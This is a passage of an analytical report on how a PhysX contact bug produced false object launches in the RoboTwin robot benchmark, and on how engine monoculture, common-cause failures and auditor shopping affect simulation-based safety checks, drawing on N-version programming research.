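| Contacts start at 1 mm per object instead of 10 mm | 19 | 0.91 m/s |
| Overlapping bodies separate at no more than 1 m/s | 18 | 1.39 m/s |
| Can ten times heavier | 14 | 3.72 m/s |
| More solver iterations | 12 | 11.20 m/s |

*Over all 37 episodes with an artifact, including 16 successes.

The speed limit acts on the solver, so its effect shows how the can gets its speed. The contact distance acts earlier, when the engine decides which bodies touch, so its effect pointed to collision detection. Another test pointed there too. The team wrote the can's position back unchanged just before the artifact, which only clears the engine's stored contact data, and the artifact disappeared in 6 of 9 episodes.

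Finally, the team ran PhysX's contact code outside the simulator on the recorded positions. It returned all 20 false contacts that they had traced, 4 between can and basket and 16 between bowls. With the threshold from 5.4.0, it returned none of them, and 4 genuine contacts kept their depth. The team also tested another change that 5.4.0 had made to the same routine, and with that change alone, the 4 false contacts with the can remained. These tests are stronger evidence that the threshold was responsible than a comparison of whole releases, which would have shown only that something between 5.3.1 and 5.4.0 had helped.

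### The same overlap in other engines

The study also compares PhysX with MuJoCo in a stress test. The team placed RoboTwin's can at 300 positions inside its basket, with no robot in the scene, and ran each for half a second. Both engines used the same collision pieces, masses, inertias and 4 ms step. In 288 of the 300 positions, the can initially overlaps the basket by at least 5 mm. These overlaps are real and were chosen to be about as deep as the false ones. The test therefore measures how each engine removes an overlap, but doesn't show whether MuJoCo would report one that isn't there.

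| Engine and setting | Cans thrown* | Median exit speed | Median distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s | 155 cm |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 m/s | 200 cm |
| PhysX, separation limited to 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s | 10 cm |
| PhysX, separation limited to 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 3.7 cm |
| MuJoCo, default time constant of 20 ms | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 2.8 cm |
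| MuJoCo, time constant of 8 ms | 42% | 1.99 m/s | 3.8 cm |

*At least 1 m/s and 4 cm away.

MuJoCo treats contact as slightly soft and removes an overlap gradually, at a rate set by a time constant. Shortening this constant to 8 ms, the minimum MuJoCo accepts with a 4 ms step, raises the share of thrown cans from 5% to 42%. Limiting the separation speed in PhysX lowers its share from 91% to zero, so with the right settings PhysX can throw fewer cans than MuJoCo. However, many of the throws in MuJoCo's 42% only just count, and the median can still moves less than 4 cm.

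The team tried Bullet too, though not on the 300 positions. They pushed the can straight down into the basket floor and measured how fast it came out:

| Engine and setting | From 10 mm deep | From 20 mm deep |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 0.04 m/s | 4.20 m/s |
| MuJoCo, default | 0.24 m/s | 1.05 m/s |
| Bullet, default | 0.26 m/s | 1.02 m/s |
| Bullet, error correction raised to 0.8 | 2.63 m/s | 10.22 m/s |

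Bullet adds a 1 mm margin to each shape, so its overlaps are 2 mm deeper than those in the other simulators. With default settings, it behaves almost exactly like MuJoCo. With stronger error correction, it throws the can out more than twice as fast as PhysX does. At a 10 mm overlap, PhysX is the gentlest simulator, so a comparison at that depth alone would have missed its problem.

Saying "we also run it in Bullet" therefore doesn't fully describe a safety check that adds a second engine. Depending on a number in a configuration file, a PhysX pipeline and a Bullet pipeline may both throw the can, or neither may.

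MuJoCo can also report contacts that are far too deep. In a LIBERO task where a robot puts a mug into a microwave, MuJoCo reported a contact 242.8 mm deep between the mug and a plate of the microwave, while its own distance query gave 1.4 mm. The mug left the gripper at 1.57 m/s and the episode failed. Artifacts were rare on the two MuJoCo benchmarks, with 2 in 400 episodes on LIBERO and 5 in 300 on RoboCasa, but the tasks and policies differ from RoboTwin's, so the counts are not a fair comparison of the engines.

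### Wrong verdicts in both directions

To estimate how the artifacts affected RoboTwin's pass/fail results, the team replayed each affected episode with its recorded actions. They limited the thrown object's separation speed to 1 m/s from 0.1 seconds before the artifact until 0.2 seconds after it. On the five container tasks, LingBot-VA originally had 40 failures and 19 successes with an artifact. In the replays, 21 of those failures passed and 10 of those successes failed.

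The failures that pass under the limit are expected. The successes that fail under it are more interesting for a safety check, because the bug had helped the candidate in those episodes. Most of these successes come from the can task, where a can that flies up may land back in the basket. As a control, the team applied the same limit to 133 episodes without an artifact, and no outcome changed.

LingBot-VA's success rate on the five tasks rises only from 83.1% to 87.3%, because errors in opposite directions cancel. But the verdict changes in 31 of 260 episodes, or about 12%. A safety check produces verdicts on particular candidates in particular scenes, so the 12% is more relevant than the change in the average.

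This doesn't prove that the 10 lost successes were false passes. The limit slows the removal of the false overlap but leaves the overlap in place, so the replay still doesn't simulate what a real can would do. Replays in an engine with the smaller threshold are also inconclusive. In those, 9 of the 19 successes (47%) fail, but so do 27 of 197 successes (14%) that never had an artifact, because the recorded actions no longer fit the changed engine. The much higher failure rate among the 19 suggests that some of the original passes were partly due to luck.

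The bug also affected which scenes counted. RoboTwin scores a policy on a scene only if the scripted demonstration first succeeds there. On the can task, it skipped 22 scenes because the demonstration failed. The demonstration had an artifact in 16 of them, and it succeeded in 13 of those 16 with the speed limit. A safety pipeline that discards "impossible" scenarios this way could lose some of its hardest tests to an engine bug before it runs any candidate.

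### Results in the repaired engine

The team then changed the one constant in a copy of SAPIEN and ran the policies in new episodes. On the five container tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes, compared with 89 of 100 in the released engine, and the number of episodes with an artifact fell from 12 to zero. On 39 other tasks, it succeeded in 719 of 780 episodes in the repaired engine and 721 in the released one, so the repair does not make tasks easier in general.

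The improvement from 89 to 98 could be due to chance. The two runs shared 83 scenes, and the outcome differed in 10 of them, 8 in favour of the repaired engine and 2 against. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine. The evidence is firmer for HyVLA, a second policy that the team tested at greater length. Its successes rose from 269 to 290 in 300 episodes, and its episodes with an artifact fell from 40 to 1.

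The repair also changed which policy came out on top. The team ran five models in both engines and on a real two-armed robot, where each model had 10 attempts at each of three tasks:

| Model | Successes on the robot (of 30) | In the released engine (of 100) | In the repaired engine (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 24 | 89 | 98 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 23 | 86 | 98 |
| LingBot-VLA | 21 | 82 | 95 |
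| HyVLA | 20 | 90 | 94 |
| StarVLA | 10 | 60 | 71 |

HyVLA ranks first in the released engine but fourth on the robot. In the repaired engine, the ranking matches the one on the robot except for a tie at the top. The rank correlation with the robot, where 1 means the same order, rises from 0.40 to 0.97.

This is encouraging, but the top four are too close together for their exact order to mean much. HyVLA succeeded in 196 of 200 further episodes in the repaired engine. Counting all 300 of its episodes would move it to third place in simulation and lower the correlation to about 0.87. On the robot, third and fourth place differ by one attempt. On RoboDojo, another PhysX benchmark, removing artifacts from eight models' scores did not change their ranking.

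The smaller threshold also does not change how violently PhysX separates objects that really overlap. In a separate test, a heavy cube landed on a light one, and PhysX launched the light cube at 63 m/s with either threshold. MuJoCo handled the same scene without trouble.

### The delay between the fix and its adoption

NVIDIA changed the constant in PhysX 5.4.0, long before anyone connected it with flying cans. NVIDIA's *Releases* lists that version under 31 May. The year must be 2024, because version 5.6 followed the next March and Thacker (2025) describes 5.6 as the latest release in April 2025. The fix was more than two years old when the SimuGuard study appeared in October 2026.

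RoboTwin's users still didn't have NVIDIA's newer engine. SAPIEN 3.0.3 contains PhysX 5.3.1, and SAPIEN's download page offers a build of that release for Python 3.14, which came out in October 2025. SAPIEN's developers must therefore have packaged the old engine at least sixteen months after NVIDIA replaced it. RoboTwin runs on an even earlier SAPIEN release, so an upgrade would have to pass from NVIDIA to SAPIEN, then to RoboTwin, and then to each pipeline that uses RoboTwin's scenes.

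None of the people in this chain had an obvious reason to hurry, because a fix for a bug can be published before any description of it. NVIDIA's entry for 5.4.0 only refers readers to a changelog. Even someone who read the new line of code would have had to guess that a tolerance for tiny triangles determines whether a can stays in a basket.

A pipeline that can't upgrade has several ways around the fault. The team measured them on the five container tasks with LingBot-VA:

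| Engine | Successes in 100 | Episodes with an artifact |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 89 | 12 |
| Contact distance of 1 mm per object | 95 | 6 |
| Another built-in contact routine | 97 | 3 |
| Smaller threshold | 98 | 0 |

NVIDIA's documented remedy, limiting separation speed, did worst when the team kept it on for whole episodes. It helped with the can and the bowls, but on a task with other objects and a basket, LingBot-VA's successes fell from 18 to 10 out of 20. Because a workaround can fix one scene but break another, a checker who adopts one has to rerun every scenario, not only the one that prompted it.

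### Causes still untraced

The team traced the fault all the way from the constant to the verdict only on RoboTwin. RoboDojo and RoboLab run PhysX on GPUs, where different code generates the contacts and also reports overlaps that do not exist. In one RoboDojo scene, PhysX reported a 13 mm overlap between a test tube and its rack and threw the tube at 2.6 m/s. The overlap disappeared when the team ran the same scene on the CPU version. The GPU version does not use the small-triangle threshold, so upgrading to 5.4.0 because of that threshold would not help there. The cause of the GPU fault remains unknown.

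The detector is also less reliable outside RoboTwin. Human review found that only 26% of flagged episodes on RoboLab and 30% on RoboDojo contained a real artifact. The detector saves people from watching thousands of videos, but its flags are not reliable enough to overturn verdicts on their own.

The study doesn't show that any policy learned to trigger the fault. The scripted demonstration triggers it too, and the fault usually turns a policy's success into a failure. Reinforcement learning in the faulty engine would therefore more likely produce a policy that keeps cans away from thin walls than one that bounces cans off them. The study shows that an engine bug can decide verdicts by accident, but the can in the basket is a poor test of whether a search would find and use a bug that helps the candidate.

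## Calculating what one bug does to many pipelines

How much harm a fault like the one in PhysX does across many organisations depends on which engines each of them runs.

Suppose twelve organisations each run a pipeline, and a developer submits the same robot controller to all of them. The controller is unsafe because it sometimes leaves a full mug balanced on the edge of the table. Any one engine has a 0.1 chance of missing this and producing a false pass. That figure is an assumption, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. All twelve use the same scenarios and specification, so pipelines with the same engine return the same verdict. They could be arranged in three ways:

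- **A:** All twelve use one engine.
- **B:** There are three engines, with four pipelines on each.
- **C:** Every pipeline runs all three engines and follows the unanimity rule, which means it accepts a candidate only if every engine passes it.

If the engines err independently, the results are:

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one false pass | Chance of twelve false passes | Expected number of false passes |
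|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.271 | 0.001 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.012 |

In A, the one engine misses the danger for either every pipeline or none, so the first two figures are both 0.1. In B, the chance that all three engines catch the danger is 0.9³ = 0.729, so the chance of at least one miss is 0.271. The chance that all three miss it is 0.1³ = 0.001. In C, a pipeline errs only if all three engines do, and because every pipeline runs the same three, all twelve err together.

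The expected number is the same in A and B because each pipeline relies on one engine with a 0.1 chance of error, regardless of which engines the others use. It falls only when each pipeline runs several engines.

Spreading the pipelines over three engines changes how the failures are grouped. B has a 0.243 chance of producing four false passes, a 0.027 chance of eight and a 0.001 chance of twelve. Whether B is better than A depends on how the harm grows with the number of false passes. If one approval is enough to put the robot on sale, B is nearly three times as bad. But if twelve hospitals each rely on their own checker, a failure in all of them at once would leave nowhere to send the patients. If the harm in that case grows with the square of the number of false passes, the expected harm is 14.4 units in A and 5.76 in B.

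B also makes errors easier to notice. Whenever four or eight pipelines wrongly accept the controller, the others reject it, and anyone who compares the verdicts can investigate the disagreement. In A, all twelve pipelines agree, so comparing their verdicts can't reveal an error.

### Choosing the most lenient check

A developer who needs only one approval has no reason to submit to all twelve organisations. MuJoCo and Bullet are free to download, so the developer can run the controller in several engines privately, see which one passes it, and go to an organisation that uses that engine. No checker records the failures. With three independent engines, an unsafe controller has a 0.271 chance of passing at least one. With ten, the chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. So if each pipeline still uses only one engine, a wider choice of engines makes a false pass easier to get.

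A developer can do this in good faith. After seeing cans fly out of baskets in PhysX, they may believe that the engines in which the controller fails are at fault.

A known bug makes the choice even easier. Suppose a published fault guarantees that the controller will pass in one engine. If all twelve pipelines use that engine, all twelve accept the controller. In B, four accept it. In C, the pipelines accept it only if the other two engines also miss the danger, which has a probability of 0.01 if they err independently.

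The best evidence about what happens when companies choose their own checker comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants there normally hired and paid their own auditors, and 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Audits were often priced below the cost of taking the measurements.

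For half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without notice, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. Auditors working under these rules were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance, and the plants then polluted less. The result held when the team compared the same auditors under both systems, so it wasn't simply due to better auditors joining the new one. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell which mattered most.

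The Gujarat auditors adjusted or invented readings to keep their clients. An honest organisation that tests in a simulator can still give the convenient answer just because of the engine it uses, and repeating the test in the same engine would confirm that answer.

California's new law on independent AI checks, signed on 9 September 2026, leaves room for this kind of choice. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an organisation applying for state designation proposes its own benchmarks, technologies and methods. It may accept payment from the company it assesses if the payment doesn't depend on the result. No developer has to use such an organisation, but a completed audit can count as evidence in a lawsuit over harm. The law doesn't mention simulators, but the annual summaries of methods it requires could include engine names and versions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns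 more generally that audit standards can become so flexible that companies shop around for a favourable opinion.

Assigning the pipeline at random would bring the developer's chance in B back down from 0.271 to 0.1. Requiring a pass from one pipeline on each engine would lower it to 0.001, the same as in C, without any organisation having to install a second engine. Either version of unanimity would also reject more safe candidates.

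### A cause that affects every engine

The figure of 0.001 is correct only if the engines err independently, which is unlikely. PhysX and MuJoCo pipelines may both miss a contact that begins and ends between two time steps. All three engines may also load the same scene file with the wrong weight for the mug. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes the same problem for software that audits AI agents. A simple hand-written verifier shares no AI model with the agent it audits, but it may read the same records through the same faulty connection. The people who wrote the verifier and those who configured the agent may also have made the same mistake in the specification, which no software inventory would list.

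To include such a cause in the calculation, suppose that it makes all three engines miss the danger with a chance of 0.02. Each engine's total chance of a false pass stays at 0.1, so its other errors have to become slightly rarer. Call the chance of those other errors q, given that the shared cause is absent:

0.02 + 0.98q = 0.1, so q = 0.08 / 0.98 ≈ 0.0816

With the unanimity rule, a pipeline now gives a false pass if the shared cause is present, or if it is absent and all three engines err separately:

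0.02 + 0.98q³ ≈ 0.02 + 0.0005 = 0.0205

That is about twenty times the figure of 0.001 for independent failures, even though no engine has become worse. The expected number of false passes in C rises from 0.012 to about 0.25. The expected number in A and B stays at 1.2, but the chance that all twelve pipelines in B fail together also rises to 0.0205.

Adding engines beyond the second hardly helps. Under the unanimity rule, the chance of a false pass is 0.0265 with two engines, 0.0205 with three, and 0.0200 with five. No number of engines can bring it below 0.02, so further effort is better spent on finding the shared cause.

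Reliability engineers use a similar calculation for backup equipment. The beta factor is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause, and here it is 0.02 / 0.1, or 20%. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the beta-factor model is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics. Typical values are 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and the paper uses 20% for a "poorly separated" system.

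The share can be much higher for software, because identical copies of a program contain the same bugs. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a case study of nuclear plant controls, assigns some groups of processors a beta factor of 12.3% for hardware and 56.8% for software. The software value comes from a scoring table that the study adapted for systems with little diversity, not from counted failures. Different physics engines should share fewer failures than identical copies do, but nobody has measured how many fewer for safety checks.

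The shared part is also harder to measure. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers generally know a lot about a component's total failure rate but very little about its common-cause failures. A checker could estimate the 0.1 by running one engine on candidates with known outcomes. Estimating the 0.02 requires cases in which all the engines fail together. There may be only a handful of those, so repeating the calculation with several values is safer than trusting one.

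### The case for one common engine

Sharing one engine has good reasons behind it. Twelve organisations that share an engine will run more scenes in it than any of them could alone, and each can report the faults it finds, so one repair fixes a fault for all twelve. Their results are comparable, so a regulator who sees two different verdicts knows the difference comes from the scenarios or the specification. Building a scene once also takes less work than building it three times.

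The industry is already moving toward a shared engine. The Linux Foundation (2025) announced in September that it would host Newton, an open-source physics engine for robots developed jointly by Disney Research, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA. DeepMind also maintains MuJoCo, and NVIDIA maintains PhysX. If the users of both engines move to Newton, more people will be looking for bugs in the same engine, but it will be harder to compare two separately developed engines. Newton is built on Warp, one of the engines in which fuzzing found bugs.

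How much better would one engine have to be to match three under the unanimity rule? With the shared cause included, its false-pass chance would have to fall from 0.1 to 0.0205, an improvement of about fivefold. The answer changes a lot with the share of errors that the engines have in common:

| Share of false passes from a common cause | False-pass chance with three engines | Improvement one engine needs |
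|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0010 | 100-fold |
| 1% | 0.0020 | 51-fold |
| 5% | 0.0059 | 17-fold |
| 10% | 0.0107 | 9-fold |
| 20% | 0.0205 | 5-fold |
| 50% | 0.0501 | 2-fold |

A fivefold reduction may be achievable, depending on which errors the developers can fix. If they can't remove the shared cause, it still accounts for 0.02, and they have to cut the engine's other errors from 0.0816 to about 0.0005, roughly 150-fold. This might happen if the shared cause is a wrong weight in the scene file, which no repair to the engine will correct. If the cause is contact testing once per time step, a common engine could take smaller steps and reduce both kinds of error. Knowing which errors the engines share would therefore help in choosing between one engine and three.

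Software engineers have long debated whether to write several versions of a program or one good one. The blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) describes computer scientist Lui Sha's argument that, with a fixed budget, a single reliable implementation almost always beats three that vote. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) used two earlier experiments to examine the opposite claim, that several versions are the better investment.

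In one experiment, 27 programs written to the same specification each ran a million tests. Single programs failed on an average of about 7 in 10,000 inputs. Groups of three that decided by majority failed 19 times less often, even though separately written programs tend to fail together more than chance predicts. But the best eight programs, used singly, averaged less than one failure per million inputs, about 50 times better than the average group of three. Using one of those eight would have been better than voting, if anyone could have identified them in advance. In the other experiment, voting reduced failures by a factor of between about 2 and 64, depending on which sensor failures the researchers simulated. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that nobody can assume several versions will always be more cost-effective.

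Sha's budget argument applies less to physics engines, because MuJoCo, PhysX and Bullet already exist. A checker who adds one of them must rebuild the scenes and maintain the extra software, but doesn't have to write an engine.

Users of a shared engine get the full benefit of each other's bug-finding only if they install the fixes. RoboTwin still did not have the PhysX fix after more than two years.

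### Lessons from operating systems and hiring

The comparison between software and single-crop farming became well known in computer security. In 2002, Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance endangered society because one attack could reach nearly every computer. They distinguished redundancy, which protects against random faults, from diversity, which is needed when every copy has the same weakness. By this distinction, running twelve pipelines on one engine provides redundancy but not diversity.

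Their observations about known flaws also apply here. The Slammer worm exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. Microsoft was releasing a patch about every six days, and some operators of critical systems avoided patching casually because a patch could break something. Benchmark maintainers have a similar reason to keep an old engine.

One important difference, however, is that a worm spreads from one computer to the next, while a false pass stays in its own pipeline unless the developer submits the candidate elsewhere. Another is that a partial failure can matter more among pipelines. If a worm disables a third of a country's computers, the rest can keep working, so a mixture of operating systems limits the damage. But if a third of the pipelines approve a dangerous robot, rejections from the rest may not keep it off the market.

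Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should exceed 50% of the installed base in government or a critical industry. Under the same cap on engines, six pipelines could use one engine and six another. If the engines err independently, the chance that all twelve pipelines give a false pass falls from 0.1 to 0.01, but the chance of at least one false pass rises to 0.19, and the expected number of false passes stays at 1.2. The cap would therefore make total failure less likely without making the average check more reliable.

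*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared hiring algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgement and nothing unusual happens. In the paper's model, two firms take turns in random order to hire one person each from the same pool. If both use the shared ranking, the second firm gets whoever that ranking places second. If the second firm makes its own ranking, it assesses the remaining people afresh and may spot somebody the first ranking undervalued. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions, both firms will still choose the shared algorithm, although they would hire better people on average if neither did.

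This result depends on competition for the same people, so it doesn't transfer to safety checks, where one pipeline can approve a controller without taking it away from the others. If all twelve pipelines in B switch to a single engine with a false-pass chance of 0.08, the expected number of false passes falls from 1.2 to 0.96. The difference between private and collective interests does carry over. Each organisation gains from the more accurate engine, but the chance that all twelve fail together rises from 0.001 to 0.08, and no single organisation bears that added risk.

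*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the total loss in a related hiring model and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. This gives little reassurance about safety checks, because total loss doesn't give extra weight to many failures happening at once.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) disputes the common claim that using one algorithm everywhere shuts more people out of work. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one however many algorithms are used. Hedden and Raghavan grant that different algorithms would let more people through if each firm hired everyone above a fixed score, but object that this assumes extra jobs. Safety checks do use a fixed threshold, and any number of candidates can pass. The case Hedden and Raghavan set aside for hiring therefore applies to safety checks, except that here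 the harm comes from candidates getting through.

They also find that combining algorithms works better than giving each firm a different one. In simulations with 1,000 job applicants, firms made the best choices when they all used the average of every algorithm's score, because each decision then drew on all the available information. Separate algorithms came a close second, and a single ordinary algorithm shared by every firm came last. Arrangement C similarly combines three engines for safety checks, although it requires them to agree instead of averaging their results. C is still a monoculture, because all twelve organisations follow the same three-engine procedure.

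Hedden and Raghavan doubt that such combinations are always practical, since somebody has to pay for the extra data and models. They expect competition to limit the damage from a shared algorithm, because a firm that looks for new information can hire good people its rivals overlook. Competition may not help in the same way in safety checking. An organisation that adds an engine and finds dangers its rivals miss will reject more of its paying customers, who can then take their robots to a rival.

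## Choosing engines that fail on different inputs

An organisation that adds a second engine needs one that is right where its current engine is wrong. Average accuracy is a poor guide. Two engines can each be right on 95% of scenes and wrong on the same 5%, and then the second gives no extra protection.

### What differently named engines can share

A different name or a different team is weak evidence of independence, because two engines can have the same error for several reasons:

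| Shared part | How two engines come to share it | Error that can appear in both |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Newton builds on Warp | A fault in Warp's compiler or cache |
| Equations | MJX reimplements MuJoCo's contact model | A flaw in the model itself |
| Approximation | Many engines test for contact once per time step | A fast, thin object passes through a wall |
| Object files | Both load the same mug | Wrong weight or badly fitting collision pieces |
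| Scenario description | One engineer writes the scene and converts it | A missing hand position |
| Reference data | Developers tune both engines to the same measurements | A bias in those measurements |

Two engines can also share errors through their reference data, which is easy to overlook. A careful engineer who installs a second engine will probably adjust it until it agrees with the first, which can copy the first engine's errors into the second. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a similar problem with programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor. Separate teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote the programs, and the final versions seemed perfect until a later comparison revealed a shared fault caused by an incorrect acceptance test.

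Ordinary testing can also increase the proportion of shared faults. In another reactor experiment that Bishop reviews, the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults found in three programs. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, 10 of which came from the specification. Testing had removed most of the programmers' individual mistakes but few of their shared misunderstandings. Mature physics engines may have a similar history, so a low number of open bugs doesn't show that the remaining bugs differ between engines.

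### Why separately written engines fail together

Engines can fail together even if their developers share no code, files or data, because some inputs are harder than others. An input here is a particular candidate in a particular scene. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) gives a formula for this effect in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program and the versions vote on the answer.

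Imagine all the engines that competent teams might write. For an input x, let θ(x) be the share of them that would give a false pass. If a checker picks two of these engines at random, both give a false pass on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this becomes

P(both wrong) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average chance of error, so two engines would both fail with probability E[θ]² if their failures were independent. Var(θ), the variance, measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs. It can't be negative, so randomly chosen engines fail together at least as often on average as they would if their failures were independent, and exactly as often only if all inputs are equally hard.

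Suppose θ is 0.5 on a tenth of the inputs and 0 on the rest. The average chance of error is 0.05.

| Chance that all engines give a false pass | Two engines | Three engines |
|---|---|---|
| Independence predicts | 0.0025 | 0.000125 |
| Model, over all inputs | 0.025 | 0.0125 |
| Model, on a hard input | 0.25 | 0.125 |

In the model, adding a third engine only halves false passes, whereas it would cut them by a factor of 20 if the engines failed independently. This happens even without the shared cause assumed in the earlier calculation for twelve pipelines.

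Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive at random, as in ordinary use. A search for high-scoring candidates breaks this assumption because it tends to end at hard inputs, where three engines agree on a wrong verdict with a probability of 0.125, a thousand times the probability under independence. If a developer tries ten hard inputs, and errors on one are unrelated to errors on the others, the chance that at least one input wrongly passes all three engines is about 74%. In practice, neighbouring inputs often trigger the same bug, so ten small variations on one movement would give the developer fewer than ten independent chances.

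The effect is large even when the difficulty varies much less. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, about 99% of inputs cause no errors, and the hardest cause only one version in ten to fail. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take 17 versions, but five would be enough if the versions failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee made up this distribution because nobody had measured one.

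The formula gives the average over many possible choices of engines. A particular pair can do better than that average, and two engines whose errors lie on entirely different inputs never fail together. MuJoCo, PhysX and Bullet are also not random draws from a large population. A checker therefore can't use the model to predict how MuJoCo and PhysX will behave as a pair, but the model explains why separate development alone is not enough.

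### Deliberately different methods

A checker can try to find engines that have trouble with different inputs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods. Each method now has its own difficulty function:

P(both wrong) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to have trouble with the same inputs and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes that what is difficult for one method may be easy for another. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood likewise finds that deliberately different components in redundant hardware could in theory do better than independent ones.

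Suppose engines A and B each have a 0.5 chance of a false pass on a tenth of the inputs and are right on the rest. The result depends on where the hard inputs lie:

| Hard inputs of A and B | Inputs hard for both | Both wrong, over all inputs | Both wrong, on the worst input |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same tenth | 10% | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| Unrelated tenths | 1% | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| No overlap | 0% | 0 | 0 |

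The middle row matters most for safety checks. In it, 1% of inputs are hard for both engines, even though the engines look perfectly independent over all inputs. A search that finds one of these inputs has a 0.25 chance of success, the same as if the engines shared all their hard inputs. A checker who expects such a search should therefore look for inputs that are hard for both engines and not rely on a low average correlation.

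For physics engines, this means comparing methods. An engine that calculates the exact moment of contact should detect collisions of thin, fast parts that an engine checking for contact once per time step can miss, though it may have trouble with a pile of objects that touch at almost the same time. For a task with only one mug and one basket, these two engines would be a promising pair, more so than two that both check once per step, even if one of those came from a company and the other from a university.

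Using engines that err in opposite directions can also prevent shared errors. In the reactor programs that Bishop describes, one fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, while a fault in a similar function of another program could only turn a 1 into a 0. The two faults never produced a wrong answer together. For the mug, one engine might overestimate friction and another underestimate it. If the danger is that the mug slips, only the engine that overestimates friction gives a false pass, and the unanimity rule blocks that pass. However, the engine that underestimates friction raises more false alarms.

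A checker with only one engine can still vary the inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes an experiment that repeated failed runs with slightly different inputs. The chance of failing again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. Moving the mug by a few millimetres and repeating the check takes little extra work. It should expose passes that depend on an exact position, but not those caused by a bug that affects every nearby position.

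### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 Pascal programs that used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Littlewood and colleagues later used these programs to compare voting with a single good version.

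Each program then ran on the same million inputs, and Knight and Leveson compared its 241 outputs per input with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. At least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* on the software engineering blog Shape of Code.

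Many of the shared mistakes concerned geometry. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but can give a different one when numbers are rounded. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The PhysX fault involved triangles whose corners seemed to lie almost on a line. Every collision routine has to handle such triangles, so a second engine may well mishandle them too.

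Knight and Leveson suspect that some parts of a problem are harder than others. When they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification, because researchers had already used it in an earlier experiment and corrected its ambiguities.

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped develop N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They objected that students had written small programs without a prescribed method and had tested them too little. About five years after the first report, Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered these points:

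- **Quality:** The programs failed far less often than those in the critics' experiments that had published failure rates. A participant with more than ten years of professional experience made mistakes that coincided with those of a student who had none.
- **Size:** Their programs averaged 554 lines, and a program in the critics' main experiment had 1,288. By industrial standards, both are small.
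- **Different results:** The critics had counted identical faults, but different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The critics had not tested for independence. A NASA experiment with 20 programs had, and it also rejected independence.

The reply is convincing on independence. Knight and Leveson claim only to have rejected independence for one problem, and they don't conclude that voting is useless.

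Knight and Leveson also argue that their critics' specification left little room for the programs to differ. It ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, partly so that the programs could check each other during a run. Similarly, forcing two engines to use the same time step, collision pieces and contact settings makes their results easier to compare, but also makes the engines more likely to share errors. It may be worth keeping one version of each scene with matched settings for tracing disagreements, and another built separately for the safety check itself.

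Other programs have failed together much less often. In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005) tested 34 programs that student teams in Hong Kong had written to process aircraft sensor data. In 100,000 tests, 30 programs never failed. The other four produced 57 coincident failures, never more than two programs at a time. Given how often each program failed, about 63 coincident failures would be expected by chance, so there was no excess overall. Two of the programs would be expected to fail together about 17 times by chance but never did.

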